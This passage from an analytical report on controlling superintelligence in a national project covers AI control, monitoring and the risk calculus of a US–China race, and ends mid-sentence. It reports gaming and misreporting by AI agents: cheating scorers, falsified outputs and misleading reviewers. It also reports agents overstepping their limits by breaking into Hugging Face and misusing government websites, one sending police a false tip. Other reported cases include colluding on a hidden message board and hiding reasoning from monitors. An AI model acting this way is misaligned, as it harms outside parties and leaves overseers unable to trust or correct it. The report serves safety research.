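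Those models did roughly what their testers had asked, but on the wrong target, so it would be unfair to call that scheming. But armed forces regularly rehearse cyberattacks on simulated networks, and an agent that can't tell a rehearsal from a real operation is dangerous even if it is perfectly obedient.

### Hidden reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Reading it is one of the best ways to detect plans to cheat, but this works only if the text reflects what the model is actually doing.

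Google damaged that connection by accident. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model lost points for discussing a shortcut. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety documentation. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

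This was a small run that wasn't part of building any product. In a comparable Google run, the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. That is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

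A national project could follow the same rule, but it would have to avoid the tempting quick fixes that Harris and Harris warn about. Training a model until its monitor stops raising alarms could leave the cheating in place.

Cheng also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought, better than any newer model as of October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that skill didn't exist yet.

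### Cheating on long tasks

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected 44 incidents of misaligned behavior for a report on early 2026. According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, about 25 of them involved deception, and in five of those the agent's actions could have fooled users even on a closer look. METR also found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that would take eight hours or more. One agent widened a confidence interval to make a result it had got by cheating look plausible.

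Reward hacking is researchers' term for getting a high score in a way nobody intended. If a model cheats during reinforcement learning and isn't caught, it learns to cheat more. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published simulations using models from six developers. The simulations produced related failures, including agents that altered records and hid changes to code. These were staged case studies, so they show what models can do but not how often they do it.

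In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' websites during tests and internal work. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes models that exploited software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed limits on access to public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

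Anthropic judged these incidents less serious than earlier ones. It responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That should work, but the company will learn less about how its models behave on the real internet.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure happened at OpenAI. In May and June 2026, while the company was training research models that it never meant to release, agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. In July, during tests of their hacking ability, agents used an improvised message board to cheat together. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

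Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack, but the investigators attributed roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

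Most of the agents that joined the attack wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. The scorer did not check this, and the attack earned them no extra points.

OpenAI traces the behavior partly to training that had rewarded complex cheating and partly to tasks that offered no safe way to give up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also trusted one another too readily. One stopped because it doubted it had permission to attack Hugging Face, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

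Some models read the message board, recognised that the others were hacking real infrastructure, and declined to take part. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the models' ethical training had some effect, but it didn't stop the group.

Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators saw were easy to notice and were apparently trial runs of the technique, and the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The agents were cheating recklessly on a huge scale more than they were scheming. This makes the honeypot tests less reassuring, because a model that would never sabotage a safety monitor for its own ends might still join many other agents in breaking into a company to improve their scores.

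OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it without understanding why it had failed, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day, nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

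OpenAI already had a system for monitoring chains of thought, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. Both findings suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. But OpenAI reached them after the breach, and it used what it had learned to make its monitoring better at detecting this kind of behavior, so other kinds may be harder to catch.

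The outside investigation had limits too. By agreement with OpenAI, it didn't cover the safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the company's plans to fix things. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and admitted that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers", according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

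OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the main model's weights and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. Amodei expects that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same tendencies and greater ability could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is a guess about capabilities, but the incident gives his premise some support, because the agents' misbehavior did little harm mainly due to their aims and limited abilities.

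### Doubts inside the labs

Some people who work with the newest models are more worried than the published tests would suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They say many employees no longer believe their company's strongest internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They also say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

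Two dozen anonymous people can't represent thousands of colleagues, and Mills doesn't say how many employees "many" means. The most worried people may also be the most likely to talk, as with the 12 researchers Harris and Harris interviewed. The claims are still plausible because they describe more severe versions of failures the companies have documented in earlier models. Some of the sources think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

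OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, since most of the damage came from a model that no customer had ever used. A secret government project would keep all its most dangerous models internal, at least at first, so a policy of not releasing them would give it little protection.

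### What failure would cost a state project

The failure rate depends so much on the type of work that a government can't get a single figure from this evidence. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that models got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses in Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview. METR found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful long runs. Building superintelligence would consist largely of long, difficult tasks that may have no solution, and models behave worst on such tasks. If a project's agents completed 100 of these tasks and cheated on 16, the project's staff would have to find those 16 before relying on the results. A faked result in alignment research would be particularly bad, because it could persuade the project's leaders that the next model was safe.

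If agents got around restrictions in just under 0.01 percent of their responses, they would do so nearly 100,000 times in a billion responses, and the monitors would have to pick out the few cases that mattered.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins like OpenAI's missed one. The company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the search had overlooked a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

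Both companies have since improved their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule, but it requires many people. If agents took a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, spending half an hour on each false alarm would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time staff. Managers of a rushed project would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

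Secrecy would remove some of the checks that worked in 2026. Hugging Face could announce that it had been attacked, and METR could inspect the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and open the worst to deeper study. A classified project could do this using investigators with security clearances, but if its agents strayed into a Chinese network, the victim would be unlikely to contact the project about it.

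The consequences would also be far more serious. Anthropic could apologise to the agencies whose websites Claude had misused, and OpenAI could help Hugging Face clean up, but a military agent that strayed into China's nuclear command network could set off a nuclear crisis as easily as a botched sabotage mission could. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that leaders under the pressure of such a crisis could rely too heavily on their own AI's advice, and that adversaries can manipulate the systems that give it.

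One agent resumed its attack on Hugging Face when a stranger wrote "GO", which shows how simple it could be to manipulate an agent. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A company might tolerate one mistake in 10,000 if the usual result was an unwanted form on somebody's website, but a government with thousands of agents on military networks could not accept that rate for forged orders. It would also have to measure the rate against opponents trying hard to make the agents fail.

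## Would today's methods work on systems smarter than their overseers?

Nobody knows, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Today's methods rely on somebody who can tell good work from bad, and a superintelligence would often do work that nobody could judge. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem and tested some of them. The results are promising on problems with known answers, but much weaker on the judgements a government would have to make before training a more capable system.

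### Where the difficulty comes from

Developers reward a model for behavior that looks right. Rendall and colleagues point out that this shapes what the model does, but trainers mostly don't know why the model does it, because many different goals lead to the same behavior. For example, an honest employee and one who only fears the auditors will both file accurate expense claims. Not knowing a chatbot's goals matters little, since somebody can read its answers.

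If a superintelligence designed a missile defence network, its human reviewers could judge the design no better than the rater in Aschenbrenner's example could judge a million lines of unfamiliar code. Training the system on their verdicts would reward it for explanations that convinced them, whether or not the design was safe.

If the system also had aims its developers would reject, it would have a strong reason to hide them while they could still retrain it or switch it off, and its record would look just like an honest system's. It would have this reason even if it had no hostility toward people, because a shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal.

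When a present-day model fails, engineers can study the failure and fix it, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. If a superintelligence escaped correction, people might never get a second chance. Amodei, quoted in Transformer, expects problems to be especially likely as systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful, because they could then do far more, including hiding what they do. A good safety record is therefore least informative during this transition, when a government would most want to rely on it. Rendall and colleagues worry that such a record would still lead to complacency, much as decades without nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence will work forever.

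The claim about bad aims is the most disputed part of this argument. If training reliably produces the aims that developers intend, work that overseers can't check is much less dangerous. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, rates most current models as "pretty well aligned" but still calls the problem hard and unsolved. Greenblatt told Transformer that once models are very superhuman, "lots of stuff starts breaking down".

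### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the experiment that Aschenbrenner ran with Collin Burns and others at OpenAI in 2023, a small model stands in for the human overseers of a larger one. The small model labels a set of examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the researchers train the large model on those labels. They then measure how much of the large model's ability survives the bad teaching, using a score called performance gap recovered:

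PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score after training on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, and the student would get 80 percent after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 70 percent after training on the teacher's faulty labels, it has closed half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

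Burns and colleagues recovered only part of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues later tried again at Anthropic, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, training a student about eight times the size of its teacher to judge chatbot answers as people would. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap (a PGR of 0.23). Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

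That is close to a complete solution of the exercise, but the result transferred poorly. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another good one worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out what the larger model knew, so this failure is weak evidence against the approach.

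A bigger limitation is that nobody can calculate a PGR without the correct labels. Wen and colleagues had those labels but hid them from the agents. A superintelligence project could train its system with the same method and never find out whether it had recovered 97 percent of the gap or 23 percent. The student in these experiments also had no incentive to mislead its teacher.

### Debate and chains of overseers

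Debate is a way to help a weak judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The hope is that a false argument will contain a flaw that the opposing system will point out, so the judge only has to assess that flaw.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied debate and three other contests between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually stronger system trying to defeat it, called the Houdini. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

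They rated the players with Elo scores, as chess federations do. If the Guard's rating at a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two sides with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about one game in 11. Each model also has a rating for its general ability, but more general ability doesn't always help in a particular game. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so becoming smarter wouldn't help either of them.

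Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games when the system being overseen was 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability. The rates were 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code, 9.4 percent in Wargames and 51.7 percent in Debate, where a judge choosing at random would succeed 50 percent of the time. The estimated rates fell further as the gap widened.

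Those estimates already allow for a chain of overseers like the one Aschenbrenner proposes, in which oversight has to succeed at every step. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, raising capability in small steps helps a great deal if the Guard has the advantage when the two sides are equally capable, but a single step is best if the Houdini does. So whether Aschenbrenner's plan would work depends partly on whether catching a hidden flaw is easier than hiding one, which probably varies by task.

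Some of the detailed results are more hopeful. Judges of debates improved as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, smarter Houdinis won more often because more of their sabotaged programs ran properly, but they were no better at hiding the flaw. The models date from early 2025 and were playing games because a prompt told them to, so the 9.4 percent figure does not predict how often anyone would stop a real escape. Greenblatt says basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, though researchers have put less effort into them than he had hoped.

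Engels and colleagues also show how to use the risk from each new generation of AI to calculate a half-life of control, the time until the chance that people still have control falls to one half. If each generation carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, the probability that people still have control after n generations is (1 − p)^n. If a new generation arrives every three months, the half-life would be about 17 years at a 1 percent risk per generation and about 20 months at 10 percent.

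### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. It is attractive because it could in principle distinguish a model that is honest from one that acts honestly only because it might be checked, which monitoring their behavior alone could not do.

It is hard to know whether the tool works, as one method devised by Wen and colleagues' agents illustrates. The method searched the student's internal states, without any labels, for a pattern that separated true answers from false ones. It could find such a pattern but not determine which side was "true", so it chose the side that agreed more often with the weak teacher. This was sensible because the teacher was right more often than not, and the method reached a PGR of 0.93. On questions that people usually get wrong, the same step would mark the falsehoods as true.

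Developers can test a lie detector on models they have trained to lie, but they would then have to assume that a superintelligence that learned to lie by itself represents its lies in the same way. AI systems might be better than people at this research, since they may "think" in a language closer to that of the model they are studying, but someone would then have to check those systems.

### AI systems that do the research

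Like Aschenbrenner, Leike hopes to hand much of alignment research to AI systems. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that this research, too, is easier to check than to produce.

The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to two days, reading the literature, training a model for about half an hour at a time and sharing what they found. A method scored well only if it improved the model on every one of three to five tests, whose questions the agents never saw. The researchers rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

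The agents reduced all ten failures. The gains also appeared on a separate test the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they had roughly 150 scored attempts while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

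A superintelligence project would need AI systems to align models more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of its normal alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

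This is impressive, and the closest anyone has come to testing one step of Aschenbrenner's chain. The step was very small, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 was also working to raise its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 percent, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Nobody knows whether the improvement would last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks afterwards, which is how developers now build much of a model's ability.

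Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents changed one answer at a time and watched whether their score rose, which revealed the hidden correct labels. None of the researchers had predicted this or the other tricks the agents found. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents aren't good enough at locating cheating, which is a problem for plans to have agents police one another.

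*Aligning Autoresearch* also found that people still matter a great deal in coming up with research ideas, but Chen and colleagues found that giving their agents a human idea to start from made no difference. The results probably differ because the people in *Aligning Autoresearch* were helping to create new tests, whereas Chen and colleagues had chosen the tests before their agents began. Agents are already very good at raising a score, so people are needed most for deciding what the score should measure.

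That decision is hard for failures nobody has seen yet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on until somebody builds a test for a new kind of failure. They also worry that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment would then take far longer than half an hour, while researchers who want more capable models would still get quick results, so alignment could fall behind capabilities even as it improves.

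### Errors that nobody catches

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Suppose researchers train a small model to be deceptive and then find a way to detect the deception. Experts disagree about how much that should reassure anyone about the next large model, and no experiment can settle the question without putting the large model in a position to do serious harm.

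People make mistakes on such questions too, but training on human approval teaches an AI system to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Its mistakes may also be strange. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check the file name. Fast agents would also produce far more research than people could read carefully.

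Studies that are each sound can together support a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming in a new model, and each had a 30 percent chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models think, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss scheming, the chance is at least 10 percent. Copies of one AI system would share training and many blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues note that debate and similar methods have no good way to account for this.

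Science usually recovers from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and this mistake caused no deaths before experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. But an alignment researcher who wrongly declares a superintelligence safe may learn of the error only after the system is out of control.

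Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how common such errors are, which would be hard to do, but they suggest two useful trials. In one, a team would use an agent to hide errors in a body of research, and another team would try to find them with AI help. In the other, agents would be given research projects that people had already finished, but too recently to be in the agents' training data, so their results could be checked against known answers. A government that planned to stake a superintelligence project on automated research could fund both trials now.

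### Yudkowsky and Soares, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that none of this will work in time. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they predict that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

As one reply restates the argument, developers can train a system only on tasks they can grade, in settings where it can't cause a disaster. A superintelligence would have options that never came up in training, perhaps including replacing people with puppets that praise its work. Training would never have taught it to reject such options, and most of the ends it might pursue would leave no room for human beings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to contraception. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but it never prepared them for contraception,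 which people now use to have fewer children.

Yudkowsky does not think gradual progress changes this. He argues that developers will still eventually move from systems whose failures they can study to one whose failure would leave them no chance to learn from it, and their methods must work on that system the first time. He and Soares also do not expect AIs working as researchers to help. They write that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and that one smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust until someone already had.

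In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers no real evidence for its thesis. They have a stake in the matter, since their critics say their AI work will destroy the world, but they are right that near-certainty needs more than a plausible story.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, the more detailed reply, restates the argument and says an AI takeover is plausible, but sees no basis for putting the probability above 98 percent. It argues that evolution's training carried over fairly well, since most people still want children of their own even though contraception is available. It also says that models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, follow them in other languages and in programming.

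The post then describes how people might avoid having to trust any system with unlimited power. Developers would begin with agents that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take an expert a year. They would ask these agents to build a system that people could trust with two-year projects, and so on. The one-year agents could check the stronger system by pooling their efforts, or by giving it hard forecasting questions from the past whose answers only the agents knew. Betraying anyone would require the agents to disobey on a task very similar to those they were trained on. Developers could also run many agents at once. If they ran 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person, the copies would do 100,000 years of work in a year.

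Commenters on the post objected that it assumes its conclusion by starting with a trustworthy researcher. One recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it were holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. The commenter asked readers to imagine the same trick applied to arguments that an alignment plan will work. The author replied that people need to directly align only the first such system, which need not be much smarter than they are.

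The dispute is mainly about whether that one-year researcher can be trusted. Chen and colleagues' results count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI can't usefully help before it is too dangerous to trust, at least for failures that people can already measure. But the optimistic route requires agents that stay honest through a year of work that nobody can fully grade, and current agents cheat most on long, hard tasks. The post concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with any probability of takeover between 10 and 90 percent. This seems right, and even a 10 percent chance is alarming.

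Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, makes the gradualist case. He expects developers to fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because he thinks progress is smooth and no single new model will bring a decisive advantage. Advocates of a national project can't easily use this argument, since they want to hurry because they expect a small lead to become decisive. They could say that the advantage will build up over several generations, each still correctable. But then the project would have to stop and check each generation properly, and a small lead might not leave time for that.

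### Is alignment the kind of problem a crash programme can finish?

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), Friederich and Dung reject the idea that success in alignment would be as clear as it was for the physicists at Los Alamos, whose bomb would either explode or fail to. They find that people who talk of "solving the alignment problem" often treat alignment as all or nothing, as a single natural category, as mainly a matter for scientists and engineers, as realistically achievable, and as having a clear test of success. They argue that any of these assumptions may be false, and that together the assumptions may push society towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible.

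An official who believes alignment is a single technical problem will ask how much money and how many researchers it would take to solve it by 2028. If alignment is a matter of degree and has no agreed test, nobody can answer that question, and the official may take a rising score on tests for ten known failures as a sign that the project is nearly finished.

The criticism applies less to Aschenbrenner and to Harris and Harris, because neither treats alignment as all or nothing. Aschenbrenner talks about partial methods and muddling through, and Harris and Harris want control that is good "enough". But Harris and Harris also want the project to halt if the evidence looks bad, and without a clear test for when to stop, its leaders could always find a reason to continue.

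In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. A national project would face these questions immediately. An AI that faithfully obeyed the president might be badly aligned with Congress, and very badly aligned with people in other countries, even if its engineers had done everything right.

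### A safety case for the next training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a safety case for advanced AI would have to include an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, and that estimate must be low and well calibrated. If developers gave a well-calibrated estimate of 1 percent for each of 100 models, about one of them would be scheming.

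Developers would need to define "low" as a number. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Each trial would have to be as demanding as real use, and nobody can run even one such trial of a superintelligence with real power.

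The model doesn't exist before its training run, so the case would have to predict its behavior from earlier models. Waiting until release to make this prediction would be too late, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would forecast a new generation's failures from those of earlier generations, but so far it is only an idea for future research.

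The case would also have to show that good behavior in tests will carry over to situations with new options and higher stakes, even though models can often recognize a test. Developers can get part of this evidence for current models from realistic trials such as Google's honeypots, but they have nothing comparable for a system well beyond human ability.

Developers now combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing, warns that extra layers add no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. For instance, if a model can hide its plans from a monitor that reads its reasoning, adding another monitor that reads the same text won't help much. Engineers in other fields have ways to map how pieces of evidence depend on each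 other, and Bowkis and colleagues think these could help. But some shared weaknesses will be unknown, so these methods will miss them.

Bowkis and colleagues add that if the new model is going to do alignment research itself, the safety case must estimate how likely it is that people will be able to judge that research, since the next safety case will depend on it. Nobody has a tested method for making that estimate.

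With the evidence available in December 2026, a careful developer could make a reasonable case for training a slightly more capable model, monitoring it closely and giving it work that people can check. Audits for known failures, honeypot results and records of what the monitors had caught could support that case. The developer could provide the same kinds of evidence for a model far more capable than its overseers, but would have to guess how much that evidence meant.

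## How much risk of losing control could a rival's progress justify?

A government that can't measure the risk of losing control of a superintelligence still has to decide how much of that risk to accept. How much more risk competition with China justifies depends mainly on how likely China is to build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and on how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with a loss of control. Depending on these two factors, a 10 percent risk may be well worth taking or far too high.

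### Putting a number on "well enough"

A simple version of the decision needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that the United States loses control if it builds superintelligence.
- q is the chance that China builds it if the United States doesn't.
- r is the chance that China then loses control.
- d is the badness of Chinese dominance, on a scale where a loss of control counts as 1 and a world without superintelligence counts as 0.

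If the United States builds, the expected harm is p. If it holds back, China builds with probability q. China then either loses control, which does a harm of 1, or keeps control and dominates, which does a harm of d. Building is therefore the lesser risk only if

p < q(r + (1 − r)d)

The right-hand side is the highest risk of losing control that China's progress could justify. Amodei's warning about China covers both of the dangers in the brackets. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks and, "even if they avoid those risks," could dominate democracies militarily.

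In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a numerical example. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. They suppose that the US government considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as a loss of control, so d is 1. The value of r then makes no difference, and the limit is q, or 0.2. Since 0.1 is less than 0.2, a state that cares only about its own survival will build, even though doing so endangers everyone else.

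Now suppose that China would have a 30 percent chance of losing control, and that Chinese dominance would be a tenth as bad as a loss of control. The limit falls to 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.074. The United States should now hold back, even though the danger from its own system and the chance that China builds one are unchanged.

| Chance that China builds (q) | Chance that China loses control (r) | Badness of Chinese dominance (d) | Highest acceptable risk (p) |
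|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | any | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

Harris and Harris interviewed 12 researchers, who typically put the risk at 10 to 80 percent. A 10 percent risk would be acceptable in all but one row of the table, while an 80 percent risk would not be acceptable in any of them.

The formula assumes that an American superintelligence would certainly stop China from building its own, and that the race couldn't start a war. It also leaves out the benefits of a superintelligence that people control and the harm an American government might do with one.

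The answer can depend entirely on whether an American system would stop China from building superintelligence. In the table's second row, the limit is 13 percent, so a 10 percent risk is acceptable. But if the American system protects the United States from Chinese dominance without stopping China from building superintelligence, there is still a 20 percent chance that China builds it, and a 30 percent chance that China loses control if it does. The total risk from going ahead is then 15.4 percent, which is over the limit.

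### If China is certain to build

Suppose that China is certain to build superintelligence and is exactly as careless as the United States. Then q is 1 and r equals p, so the limit is p + (1 − p)d. This is higher than p unless disaster is certain or Chinese dominance does no harm. Even if each country had a 90 percent chance of losing control, building would look slightly better. The world would face the same 90 percent risk either way, and the United States would avoid being dominated.

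The arithmetic is right, but it shows how much depends on being sure that China will go ahead. If both countries are equally careless, building is the lesser risk only when

q > p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

If d is 0.1, a 10 percent risk of losing control is justified only if there is at least a 53 percent chance that China would build superintelligence. A 50 percent risk requires a 91 percent chance. So the more dangerous the technology, the more confident a government has to be that nobody can stop or dissuade its rival.

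China's choice also depends partly on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a game between the two countries. In the simplest version, both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding shared dangers to the model, such as misaligned AI, can make cooperation possible. In some of the resulting games, called trust dilemmas, each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

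The United States could also try to lower r. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. The same reasoning supports sharing alignment research with China. In the last row of the table, cutting China's chance of losing control from 30 percent to 10 percent would lower the limit from 0.37 to 0.19. A safer Chinese project would weaken the case for an American one, at least for anyone who fears a loss of control more than Chinese dominance.

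### A sudden leap

Katzke and Futerman give their example to show how a state might reason. They then argue that racing is a mistake by granting the assumptions of people who want to race and asking what else follows from them.

The main assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this probably requires a sudden leap in capability. If AI improved gradually, other states would see the advantage coming and could build up their own projects, steal the leader's research or attack its data centres before the leader secured it.

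But a sudden leap would also make control harder, because researchers would have very little time to replace safety methods that stopped working. Anyone who sets d high because they expect superintelligence to be decisive should therefore set p high too.

It is easy to miss this by taking each number from a different picture of the future. Suppose that q is 0.2 and the two countries are equally careful:

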